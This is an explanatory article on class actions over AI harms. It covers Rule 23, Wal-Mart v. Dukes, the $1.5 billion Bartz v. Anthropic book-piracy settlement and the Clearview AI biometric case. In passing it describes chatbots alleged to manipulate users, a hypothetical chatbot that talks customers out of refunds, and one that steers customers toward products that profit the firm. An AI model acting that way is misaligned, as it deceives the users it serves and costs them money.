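# Class actions over harms caused by AI models

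## How a class action works and why AI harms test it

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group. The outcome binds the whole group, including members who took no part and may never have heard of the case. Class actions are mainly American, though some European countries have similar collective actions. Lawyers use them when one company has done much the same thing to many people, such as charging an unlawful fee or fixing a price.

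In recent years lawyers have brought class actions over harms caused by artificial intelligence. Some suits target developers, the companies that build AI models, and others target deployers, the companies that use a model on or for other people, such as a landlord who screens tenants with a score. The complaints concern pirated books, scraped photographs of faces, discriminatory scores, fake sexual images of real people, invented accusations, and chatbots that allegedly manipulated their users. Much of this harm is small for each person but affects many people. A single faulty model can slightly wrong a million people, hardly any of whom could afford to sue alone. Whether they can sue as a class depends largely on procedural rules that took their modern form in 1966.

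### The course of a case

Suppose a subscription company uses an AI model to calculate customers' refunds, and a flaw in the model leaves a million customers short by $30 each. In an ordinary lawsuit, the court would decide only the claims of the customers who sued. *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes the class action as an exception to that rule. One or two customers file the complaint as named plaintiffs. They propose a class definition, perhaps everyone in the United States whose refund the model calculated between two given dates, and a judge decides whether to approve the class.

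The judge's agreement to let a case proceed as a class action is called class certification. In federal courts it is governed by Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The official text is on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, with notes from the committee that drafted it. The judge must decide as early as is practicable. An order granting certification defines the class and its claims and appoints its lawyers, called class counsel. Either side can ask an appeals court to review the decision, normally within 14 days. If the judge refuses certification, the named plaintiffs may continue alone, but they will not do so when only $30 is at stake.

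If the class seeks money, the court must then order the best practicable notice to its members, including an individual message to everyone who can be identified with reasonable effort. The notice explains in plain language what the case is about and how to leave the class, which is called opting out. Anyone who does nothing stays in the class, and the judgment binds them whether the class wins or loses. The 1966 committee deliberately prevented people from waiting for a favourable verdict before joining.

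Few cases get that far. Most settle, and the defendant typically pays a lump sum, called the settlement fund, which is divided among class members, lawyers and administrators. Members often have to file a claim to get anything, so the number who are paid depends heavily on the claims rate, the share of eligible people for whom someone files one. In return for the payment, the class gives the defendant a release, the part of the settlement that lists the claims its members give up.

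A class settlement takes effect only if the judge, after a hearing, finds it fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge considers, among other things, how the money will reach class members, how much the lawyers will take and whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length. Any class member may object. Class counsel usually earn nothing unless the case succeeds, and the Congressional Research Service notes the concern that they may put their fee ahead of their clients' recovery when they negotiate. A class member with $30 at stake has little reason to monitor them, so the judge's supervision is needed. Defendants complain that claims on this scale can pressure a company into settling a weak case that it would probably have won at trial.

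### The tests in Rule 23

The plaintiffs carry the burden of proving that their case qualifies. Every class has to pass four tests under Rule 23(a).

Numerosity requires a class too large for all its members to join the suit by name. Courts generally accept anything above 40, so this requirement seldom causes trouble. Commonality requires at least one shared question whose answer helps decide everyone's claim. In the refund case, that might be whether the model systematically underpaid. Typicality requires the named plaintiffs' claims to resemble those of the people they represent, so a customer whose refund went missing because a clerk mistyped her address would be a poor choice. Adequacy requires that the named plaintiffs and their lawyers have no serious conflict of interest with the class, and that the lawyers be competent to handle the case.

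Courts also want a class with clear boundaries, and some require a reliable, workable way to identify its members. The subscription company knows whose refunds it calculated, but a company that runs an image generator may not know who appears in the photographs its users uploaded.

A class that passes all this must still fit a category, and the category depends mostly on what the plaintiffs want.

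Most plaintiffs want money, so they use Rule 23(b)(3), a category added in 1966. It also requires predominance, meaning that shared questions outweigh individual ones, and superiority, meaning that a class action is better than other ways of handling the dispute, such as a few test cases. The committee's examples of predominance fit AI rather well. A fraud that relied on similar misrepresentations to many people might suit a class, even if each victim later had to prove her own loss, but it might not if the statements varied materially between victims or people relied on them to different degrees. The committee also thought most mass accidents unsuitable, because liability, defences and damages would differ from person to person and the class action would split into separate trials.

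Plaintiffs who want the company to change its conduct use Rule 23(b)(2). They ask the court to declare the conduct unlawful or to issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The remedy must help either every class member or none of them. An order to stop using a biased hiring model fits because it protects every applicant. The category grew out of suits against racial segregation that ended in a single order of this kind. Members have no right to opt out of a (b)(2) class, and the court does not have to notify them.

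Another category, Rule 23(b)(1), covers disputes in which separate lawsuits might impose incompatible duties on the defendant or use up a limited fund before everyone could claim from it.

Rule 23(c)(4) lets a judge certify a class for particular issues only. In the committee's example, a court decides liability for fraud once for the whole class, and members then prove their losses individually. A court could likewise decide in one proceeding whether an AI model was defective. Class members would not each have to prove the defect, but this would do little for people with $30 at stake, who are unlikely to come forward to prove their losses.

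### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

The Supreme Court made commonality harder to prove in June 2011, in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. The plaintiffs wanted to represent about 1.5 million women who they alleged had received lower pay and fewer promotions than men at the retailer's 3,400 stores. Local managers made those decisions largely as they saw fit. The lower courts had allowed the class, but the justices reversed by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

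Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion, much of which appears in the free online textbook chapter *Class Actions* from Open Casebook, observes that any competent lawyer can list questions that a class shares, such as whether all the plaintiffs work for Wal-Mart or whether their managers have discretion over pay. Sharing such questions is not enough. The plaintiffs must show that one proceeding can produce "common answers" that help resolve the whole case. In a discrimination suit, each woman's claim depends on why a manager passed her over, and Scalia found no "glue" to hold together the reasons for millions of separate decisions. The only company-wide policy that the plaintiffs had convincingly proved was letting local managers decide, which he considered the opposite of a uniform practice. He reasoned that some managers would have applied fair criteria, others would have rewarded things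 like test scores that happened to favour men, and still others would have discriminated on purpose, so proof against one manager would prove nothing about another.

The Court found the plaintiffs' evidence of company-wide discrimination insufficient. A sociologist testified that Wal-Mart's corporate culture left it vulnerable to gender bias, but he admitted he could not say whether stereotypes determined 0.5 percent or 95 percent of employment decisions. A statistician found disparities between men and women in each region, but Justice Scalia wrote that a few stores might account for a regional disparity. The women also filed some 120 sworn accounts of discrimination, about one for every 12,500 class members.

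Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented on commonality, thought that unguided discretion could itself be the shared problem. Managers "may be prey to the biases of which they are unaware", she wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Supreme Court blocks huge class-action suit against Wal-Mart* (2011). All nine justices agreed that the women could not seek back pay through a (b)(2) class, because each would be due a different sum. The ruling did not clear Wal-Mart of discrimination, and the women were still free to sue individually, but the co-president of the National Women's Law Center told the newspaper that millions of them could not do so.

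The most useful part of the opinion for AI cases is a remark Scalia repeated from a 1982 decision. It said that if an employer used a biased testing procedure on all its applicants and employees, a class of everyone the test might have harmed would clearly satisfy commonality. Scalia noted that Wal-Mart had no such company-wide test for the decisions at issue. A hiring model that scores every applicant is much closer to one. Nine years later, Wal-Mart settled a companywide suit over sex bias in hiring by agreeing to pay $20 million and stop using a pre-employment test, according to a report quoted in ICAAD's *Wal-Mart Stores Inc v. Dukes*. A federal agency brought that suit and did not need to certify a class, so the settlement doesn't show how a court would apply Rule 23. But the agency could challenge a single test, which the women in Dukes could not.

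### Small losses, fixed sums and the need for an injury

In the example of the million customers who are each short by $30, proving that the model was at fault requires experts to examine its code and data, which might cost $2 million. No customer will spend that much to recover $30. Each has a negative-value claim, which would cost more to bring alone than it could win. As a class, the customers have $30 million at stake, and the experts cost $2 per customer.

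The case also has to be worthwhile for the lawyers. Suppose they advance the $2 million and expect a quarter of whatever the class recovers. If they win completely, they receive $7.5 million and get their $2 million back, but if they lose, they are out the $2 million. Leaving aside the value of their time, they would expect to profit if they put the chance of winning above about 21 percent.

Suppose the case settles for $10 million. After $2 million for experts, $2.5 million for lawyers and $1 million for administration, $4.5 million is left, or $4.50 per customer. If only one customer in ten files a claim and those 100,000 people share all the remaining money, they get $45 each, which is more than they lost, while the other 900,000 get nothing and still give up their right to sue.

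These calculations hold only if the same evidence can be used for every customer. If reviewing each customer's circumstances took even $40 worth of professional time, the individual reviews would cost $40 million, more than the entire amount in dispute. The predominance requirement therefore also keeps a case of this kind affordable.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, points out that AI can turn much larger claims into negative-value ones. A solid claim for $100,000 is worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate, but not if it costs $200,000. Suits about algorithms tend to be expensive because the software may belong to an outside vendor, its workings may be hard for anyone to interpret, and its owner may fight to keep them secret.

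Some statutes ease the difficulty by allowing statutory damages, a set sum or range per violation that is payable without proof of the actual loss. At $1,000 a violation, the refund class would be claiming $1 billion. Nobody would have to work out what each customer had lost, which removes an individual question and so makes certification easier. The size of the claim also gives the defendant more reason to fear going to trial.

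Anyone who sues in federal court must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Congress cannot simply waive this requirement. Since TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a case about false alerts in credit files, every class member has needed such an injury to receive damages. According to the Congressional Research Service, the injury generally has to be closely related to a kind of harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Losing $30 easily qualifies, but it is much harder to establish an injury from a false sentence that a chatbot wrote about someone and no other person read. Customers may also be unable to sue as a group, because many companies' terms of use include a class waiver, in which users give up the right to sue as part of a class.

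### One decision-maker, a million conversations

In 2026 Wilf-Townsend published what he describes as the first general account of how group litigation affects the enforcement of AI law. Its central idea is that AI pushes class actions in opposite directions.

A "homogenizing effect" appears when one system takes over decisions that many people used to make. If Wal-Mart had used a single algorithm to make its decisions, the plaintiffs could have tested it for bias and asked what the company knew when it adopted it, and the answers would have been relevant to every woman's claim. His leading real examples come from antitrust law. Renters accuse landlords of colluding by delegating their pricing to RealPage's software, which covers tens of millions of homes. Medical providers make a similar accusation about MultiPlan, whose automated tool helps set what insurers pay them. An estimated 100,000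 health plans use it.

The defendants in the RealPage litigation argue that the software only recommended rents and each landlord decided for itself. If that is right, the case has the same problem as Dukes, where many people made the decisions separately. The plaintiffs reply that RealPage policed its recommendations so closely that they amounted to orders. The same dispute is likely to recur wherever a model makes recommendations and a person gives final approval, and plaintiffs will need evidence of how often anyone rejected the recommendations.

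The "differentiating effect" appears where AI replaces something that used to be the same for everyone. If a brokerage replaces the written summaries it gave all its customers with a chatbot, each customer has a different conversation. Developers also build some randomness into language models, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. If the legal claim depends on what the company told each customer, a court may have to review the conversations one by one.

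A small change to the refund case could produce this result. If the model calculated refunds correctly but the company's chatbot talked a million customers out of asking for them, the loss would still be $30 million. But one customer might have received a false answer about the deadline, another a vague one, and a third might have received accurate information and given up anyway. A judge could reasonably conclude that the individual questions outweigh the shared ones. The plaintiffs' best hope would be to find an earlier cause that was the same for everybody, such as an instruction to the chatbot to discourage refunds.

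Wilf-Townsend himself warns against overstating the point, because conversations with human salespeople also vary. A chatbot creates a new obstacle only if it replaces something more uniform and the differences between conversations matter to the claim.

It can also be impossible to tell whom a shared cause harmed. In one of his hypothetical cases, a brokerage's chatbot steers 5,000 customers toward products that earn the firm more, when a fair chatbot would have steered only 4,000. So 1,000 people got bad advice, but because the model's answers are partly random, nobody can tell which 1,000. Another AI model may sometimes help identify the people harmed. If a faulty diagnostic tool misread people's scans, a court could run the same scans through a sound tool and compare the results. For other tasks, though, two acceptable models may disagree about the same person. Judges have also been wary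 of statistical substitutes for individual proof. In Dukes, Scalia used the phrase "Trial by Formula" to disparage trying a sample of claims and extrapolating from the results. The Court has since softened this position slightly, and lets a class rely on a statistical sample if a member suing alone could have relied on it too.

Most of this account is prediction. The brokerage is hypothetical, and for RealPage and MultiPlan, Wilf-Townsend relied on allegations and early arguments that no certification ruling had yet tested. He doesn't tally how judges have ruled on AI classes or claim to know which effect will be stronger, which he thinks depends a good deal on how lawmakers write liability rules. The legal basis for the two effects is firmer than the predictions. The remark in Dukes about biased tests supports the homogenizing effect, and the 1966 committee's note on varying misrepresentations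 supports the differentiating one, though neither was written with AI in mind. Only rulings in actual cases can show how often real models have each effect.

### What goes into a model and what it does

The best-known settlements concern inputs, the material that a company took or kept, rather than a model's behaviour. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, Clearview AI settled a suit over faces it had scraped from the web, and Google and Apple settled suits over voice assistants that recorded people by mistake. An author whose book a developer pirated has a grievance even if the resulting model never produces a harmful sentence. Lawfully licensing all the training data would not remove the grievance of a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal, because his complaint is about the model's behaviour.

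Claims about inputs suit class treatment for reasons that do not apply to claims about behaviour. The company usually did the same thing to everyone, sometimes in a single operation, and its own files may show whose material it took. Copyright law and some privacy laws also provide statutory damages. Wilf-Townsend illustrates the contrast with copyright. A searchable copy of the training data can reveal whether a developer used a particular book. Deciding whether a model's output copies that book too closely may require a separate judgment for each passage, and the answer may depend on whether the user was trying to get round the developer's safeguards.

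The line between the two is not always clear. A voice assistant that starts recording because it wrongly detected its wake word has behaved wrongly, yet the complaint is about the speech it captured. A model can also treat everyone the same way, as when a tenant-screening company applies one formula to every applicant. A class action becomes harder when the model does something different to each person and the injuries differ as well, as with false statements and manipulation. For those harms, a large settlement over books or faces is weak evidence that a class could recover anything.

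## Pirated books: the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

Among AI cases, Bartz v. Anthropic is close to ideal for a class action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took millions of books from pirate websites in a few large downloads. Most of the books came from sites with detailed catalogues, and copyright law sets a range of damages for each book.

The downloading began in early 2021, when an Anthropic co-founder copied Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021 he took at least five million files from Library Genesis, known as LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, found in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that Anthropic knew these books were pirated. The company stored them all in a central library. In 2024 it began buying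 printed books and scanning them instead.

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024 over the downloading and the further copying Anthropic did while training its models. Alsup ruled partly for each side in late June 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). He held that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He also held that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not fair use.

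Losing on training made the rest of the authors' case easier to handle as a class action, because a mass download is the same act whichever books it includes, while training's effect on the market may vary from book to book.

### Three proposed classes, one approved

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class of people who owned rights in books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but refused to certify classes for Books3 and the scanned books. He gave his reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025).

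Anthropic did not deny the downloads, but it argued that each file would have to be investigated individually to establish what it contained and who owned the copyright.

For LibGen, most of the answer came from the site's own catalogue, which the co-founder had fetched while the books were downloading. Each row described one file, giving its title, author, publisher, year, ISBN (a number that identifies a particular edition) and hash (a short code that a program computes from the file's contents). The same file always produces the same hash, so an expert can recompute the hash of any file on Anthropic's computers and check whether it matches the catalogue. PiLiMi had a similar catalogue. Before the second download, Anthropic's engineers had compared it with their LibGen books so that they took only what they lacked.

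A book's ISBN, or the equivalent number that Amazon assigns, can be used to find its registration at the US Copyright Office. Alsup limited the class to books with such a number and a timely registration, which settled several individual questions in advance. If the owner registered a book within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. If she registered it before the infringement, or within three months of publication, she can choose statutory damages without proving her losses. The certificate also lists people to notify.

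Books3 had no catalogue, only file names, and some of those were private shorthand. A file called "math", for example, held *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise*. Even a correct title and author can point to several editions with separate copyrights. Books3 also had 1,284 empty files and about 3,750 incomplete ones. Alsup thought a faster way to identify the books might exist, but the plaintiffs had had plenty of time to find one, and waiting longer would have hurt the owners of the other books. Authors whose books were in Books3 had the same grievance as those in the certified class but were left out because the pirates' records were worse. The scanned-books class failed because the fair-use ruling had removed most of its claim.

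Ownership was a more serious problem than identification. An author usually gives a publisher the exclusive right to print a book in return for royalties, so both have a stake in that right, and film companies or translators may hold other rights. Alsup limited the case to the right to make copies, put everyone with a stake in that right into the class, and allowed one recovery per book. Authors and publishers could then argue over the split without involving Anthropic. He expected few disputes because they do business together. Bartz and Johnson, both named plaintiffs, had transferred their rights to companies they owned or co-owned, so Alsup let the companies represent the class instead of the two authors.

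Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) criticised the order for glossing over ownership questions that have troubled publishing for decades. The criticism had some merit. Fifteen months later, lawyers for both sides told the court that class members kept asking how to divide payments with other claimants, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). But the ownership disputes had not prevented a settlement, and claimants were by then arguing over their shares of it.

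Anthropic also objected to "Trial by Formula", Scalia's phrase in Dukes for extrapolating from a sample. Alsup replied that the plaintiffs would list every book and that Anthropic could challenge any entry. He was unimpressed by the errors it had found so far. Its expert had reviewed 13,733 complaints from LibGen users and identified no partial books among the files Anthropic took from LibGen. The expert had also found ten files, out of five million, that contained no book.

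Alsup made certification conditional on a complete list, which the plaintiffs had to file by 1 September 2025. The final version contains 482,460 books, according to the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), or about one for every fifteen files Anthropic downloaded from the two sites. Duplicates account for some of the difference, and the rules on identifiers and registration account for much of the rest. The class excludes any book missing from the list, even one that seems to meet every other condition.

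### From $362 million to $72 billion

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, however many copies the infringer made. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing, the court can award as little as $200. The total therefore varies widely depending on the amount awarded for each work on the list.

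| Sum per book | Where it comes from | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Minimum for ordinary or wilful infringement | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum for ordinary infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

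In the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup described $750 as the minimum for ordinary infringement. In the final approval order, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had since taken over the case, called it the minimum for wilful infringement. Both are right, because wilfulness raises the maximum but not the minimum.

A jury would have chosen a figure within the range, considering Anthropic's state of mind, the owners' losses and the need for deterrence. When Alsup certified the class, nobody yet knew how many works the list would include. In its brief against certification, Anthropic had based its estimate of damages on five million works, which would come to $3.75 billion at $750 each.

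On 1 August 2025 Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to review the certification. It called Alsup's decision "rushed" and argued that courts seldom certify copyright classes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). It also complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the claim's merits. Law360's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic, PBC* records that by 14 August Anthropic was asking the Ninth Circuit to halt the trial, which Alsup had refused to delay, and that it announced a deal on 26 August. Both sides had finished their briefs on the certification appeal, but they settled before the court ruled. Other judges may find Alsup's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

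The complaint about pressure has some merit. Even if Anthropic had put the chance of a maximum award at only 2 percent and expected to pay nothing otherwise, its average loss would have been about $1.45 billion, nearly the price of the settlement. A company that might not survive the worst outcome would pay even more to avoid it.

But the claim was dangerous for its merits as well as its size. Alsup had already rejected the fair-use defence for the pirated library, and he considered the plaintiffs' case on the downloading strong. If they had won and the jury had awarded the ordinary minimum, Anthropic would have owed $362 million, about a quarter of what it agreed to pay. It paid the extra $1.1 billion to avoid an award in the upper part of the range, which it had good reason to fear because it had known the books were pirated.

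The class had its own reasons to fear an enormous verdict. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a statutory award can violate the constitutional guarantee of due process if it is wholly out of proportion to the offence. In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), a case about unlawful phone calls, the Ninth Circuit applied this limit to the total awarded to a class. At $500 a call, the verdict came to $925 million, and the appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether that was too much. Martínez-Olguín saw a similar risk that a multibillion-dollar verdict for the authors would lead to years of appeals and then be reduced.

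Judges have no obvious way to decide when such a total becomes excessive. A penalty of $750 for knowingly pirating a book does not seem outrageous, and Congress chose the figure. Across nearly half a million books, though, it adds up to far more than the owners would have earned from selling Anthropic one copy each. But reducing the total would let companies that infringe on a large scale pay less per book. Settlements let both sides avoid the question, which is one reason few courts have had to answer it.

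### What the class received

Anthropic agreed to pay the full $1.5 billion no matter how few people claimed it. Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The class was unusually easy to reach. Publishers, authors' organisations and commercial databases supplied contact details, and the administrator's letters and emails reached people connected with 99.5 percent of the listed books. By 16 April 2026 claimants had filed for 440,490 of them, or 91.3 percent. By some estimates, claims rates are usually below 10 percent, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on a watchdog blog for authors. Payments of around $3,000 a book probably also raised the rate by making the paperwork worthwhile.

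The same post sets out what remained to be shared:

- Fees, expenses, a reserve for administration and awards to the named plaintiffs take $122.5 million.
- This leaves about $1,377.5 million.
- Divided among 440,490 claimed books, that is $3,127.28 each.

If owners had claimed every book on the list, the settlement would have paid about $2,855 per book. The money left by unclaimed books more than covered the cost of the lawsuit, so the payment per claimed book was slightly more than the $3,109 that would come from dividing the whole fund equally among all the listed books. Interest and late adjustments may change the final figure a little.

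Many authors will receive only half of the payment. If a trade publisher still holds the rights and files a claim, the default is an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,560 each. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, announced that the list included 14,087 of its titles, and Writer Beware estimated that the company would receive about $21 million for them. Authors who had recovered their rights, or never sold them, keep the whole payment. The split angered some authors, who thought writers had suffered most from the piracy.

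### Objections and opt-outs

Class members submitted 350 valid, timely opt-out requests covering 1,802 books, less than half a percent of the list. The court also received 54 objections or comments, and Martínez-Olguín rejected all the objections.

Many objectors wanted more money and pointed to the $150,000 maximum. Some authors interviewed for *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) also considered about $3,100 a title small compensation for the threat they saw in generative AI. Martínez-Olguín thought the objectors had not taken the risks of a trial seriously. The class could have lost and received nothing, or won and then faced years of appeals. When one objector wanted a trial anyway, Martínez-Olguín answered that a court can approve a settlement even if some class members would rather take the risk.

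Others objected to the list itself. One complained that it excluded more than two million foreign and unregistered works, and others that it counted several books as one if they shared a single registration, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement does not affect people outside the class and that they can still bring their own claims. This answer is legally complete but gives most of them little practical help. The registration rule made the certified class manageable, but it left many other owners with negative-value claims. An owner who did not register in time cannot obtain statutory damages and would have to prove her actual loss, which might be no more than the price of an e-book, in a lawsuit that would cost far more.

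People who opted out are better placed, because their books have the necessary registrations and they can still seek up to $150,000 a book. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed lawsuits, according to Writer Beware. In one of these cases, Anthropic and the plaintiffs have agreed to private mediation by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). If those who opted out recover much more than $3,127 a book, objectors will have stronger evidence that the settlement was too small than they had at the hearing.

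Martínez-Olguín was strict about the deadline for opting out, 9 February 2026. She rejected a late request from Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had mailed three notices. She made exceptions for Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Castells had received no notice and applied a week late. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and could not understand the English notice, had learned of the settlement a day after the deadline and then suffered a stroke.

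### Claims the authors kept, and files Anthropic must destroy

Class members released only their claims over what Alsup called "past AI inputs", meaning the piracy and copying of listed books before 25 August 2025. They kept every claim about a model's output, including past output, and every claim about Anthropic's later conduct. An author can still sue if Claude reproduces several pages of her listed novel or if Anthropic pirates it again. One objector complained that the release covered only past conduct, and Martínez-Olguín pointed out that this benefits the class. A New York judge had rejected an earlier settlement over Google's book-scanning project because it released future claims.

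Anthropic must destroy the original files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and all copies made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve them. It does not have to change or delete any model. Some objectors asked for the models to be deleted, for Claude to credit its sources, for a licensing scheme or for an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The authors had little leverage to demand these changes because Alsup had ruled that training was fair use.

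Anthropic stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections. The statement does not cover Books3 or models that the company never released. In the certification order, Alsup had written that Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when the company stopped training on pirated books, so it looked for replacements of similar quality to buy. Both accounts can be true, but together they suggest that pirated books helped Anthropic develop its models, even if it trained no commercial model on text from LibGen or PiLiMi.

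### Cutting the lawyers' fee

Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually start from an attorneys' fee of 25 percent of the settlement fund, which here would have been $375 million. Class counsel first asked for $300 million, then reduced their request to $187.5 million, or 12.5 percent. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101,561,111, about 6.8 percent.

She based this figure on the lawyers' time. They had worked 22,490.6 hours by December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891. At hourly rates between $550 and $2,250, the work was worth $27.1 million. The lawyers requested 6.92 times that amount. Judges in the Ninth Circuit generally allow between one and four times the value of the hours, and she considered the request a windfall. She chose a multiplier of 3.75 because the lawyers had taken on a novel case, faced experienced opponents and risked earning nothing. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement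 Receives Final Approval* calculates that the award comes to about $2,953 an hour. The court is holding back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers report on how the payments to the class went.

The cut in the lawyers' fee from $187.5 million was worth about $195 per claimed book, but it also has a drawback for future classes. If a judge will tie the fee to hours once the fund becomes very large, lawyers have less reason to hold out for a bigger recovery, because their fee no longer grows in proportion to it. Martínez-Olguín addressed the related concern that paying by the hour penalises efficiency, saying the multiplier had already rewarded a quick settlement.

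She also awarded the three plaintiffs who represented the class $15,000 each instead of the requested $50,000. They had given evidence, travelled to hearings and helped negotiate the settlement, but had not shown that they faced retaliation for suing, which has justified larger awards in other cases.

### Appeals and first payments

In August 2026, two groups of lawyers who had worked on the case, but not as class counsel, appealed the fee award because they had received no share of it. Neither group challenged any other part of the judgment, as reported in Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). An appeal limited to fees does not delay payments under the settlement agreement, as interpreted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026).

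On 31 August a class member filed a more threatening appeal, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments as well as the fee. The court told her to refile it in the proper form, according to Writer Beware. The outcome of her appeal is unclear, but it did not stop the payments.

The administrator scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026, at about 70 percent of each award, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), this came to $2,203.56 a book, and Anthropic's stock-market listing brought forward its final deposit, from which the administrator will pay the rest. Books whose claimants still disagree about the split have to wait for a later round. In early December Bloomsbury announced that it had received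 £7.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

### Copyright suits against other developers

Authors have brought similar suits against other companies, but grouping their claims can be harder. In spring 2026, judges allowed proposed class actions against the software company Databricks and the chipmaker Nvidia to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) and *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

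Writers and artists who are suing Google over the training of its models have had trouble defining their class. In April 2025 Judge Eumi Lee struck out their first definition as "fail-safe", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit* (2025). A fail-safe class includes only people whose claims would succeed, so the court has to decide who wins before it knows who belongs, and anyone who loses was never a member and is not bound by the result. Lee accepted that the plaintiffs could fix this by including everyone in the United States who owned a US copyright in a work that Google used for training. By November the plaintiffs had proposed two new classes and three subclasses, and Google accused them of "class-litigation-by-ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit*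 (2025).

At a hearing in February 2026, Lee considered whether it was practical to group the claims of potentially thousands of authors and artists. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that Google's many existing licences for content on its platforms were a central difficulty. *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google also argued it had acquired the works legitimately, while the plaintiffs maintained that the whole case rested on one claim about the systematic copying of millions of works.

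Licences could split such a class claim into individual ones, even if Google copied every work in the same way. One artist may have accepted terms that allow the use, another narrower terms, and a third may never have dealt with Google. Alsup did not have to sort authors in this way, because Anthropic had taken the books from pirates who had no rights to grant. A developer that obtains its training data lawfully may therefore be harder to sue in a class action, besides having a better defence.

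## Scraped faces: the Clearview AI settlement and Illinois biometric law

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and kept no record of whose they were. This made the class harder to notify than in the Anthropic case, where almost all class members could be notified. The class covered most of the American public, and the company had too little money to pay them much. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the class a claim on 23 percent of Clearview's value, but an appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026.

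### A search engine for faces

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Its software scrapes (automatically copies) photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a "facial vector", a description of the face's geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. Judge Hamilton noted in the appeals court's opinion, *In re Clearview AI* (2026), that those pages can reveal the stranger's name, relationships, politics and religion.

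Clearview's early customers included police forces, federal agencies and shops that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. The plaintiffs also alleged that the company had given access to political allies, including members of Congress. Lawsuits followed a New York Times exposé in January 2020, and eleven of them ended up before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in Chicago. In her decision approving the settlement, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), she wrote that the database grew from three billion images in early 2020 to about ten billion by October 2021.

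Someone could end up in Clearview's database because a friend had posted a picture from a party. Few people in the database had heard of Clearview or accepted its terms of use, so the company had no class-action waiver to enforce against them. It also had no way to contact them.

### The Illinois statute

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, or BIPA, in 2008. It applies directly to face recognition, while the other laws that the plaintiffs invoked predate the technology or have little to do with it. Under BIPA, before a private company collects someone's fingerprint or face geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, and may disclose it only in limited circumstances.

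If a company violates a person's rights, that person can sue for actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A winning plaintiff can also recover legal fees and ask for an injunction.

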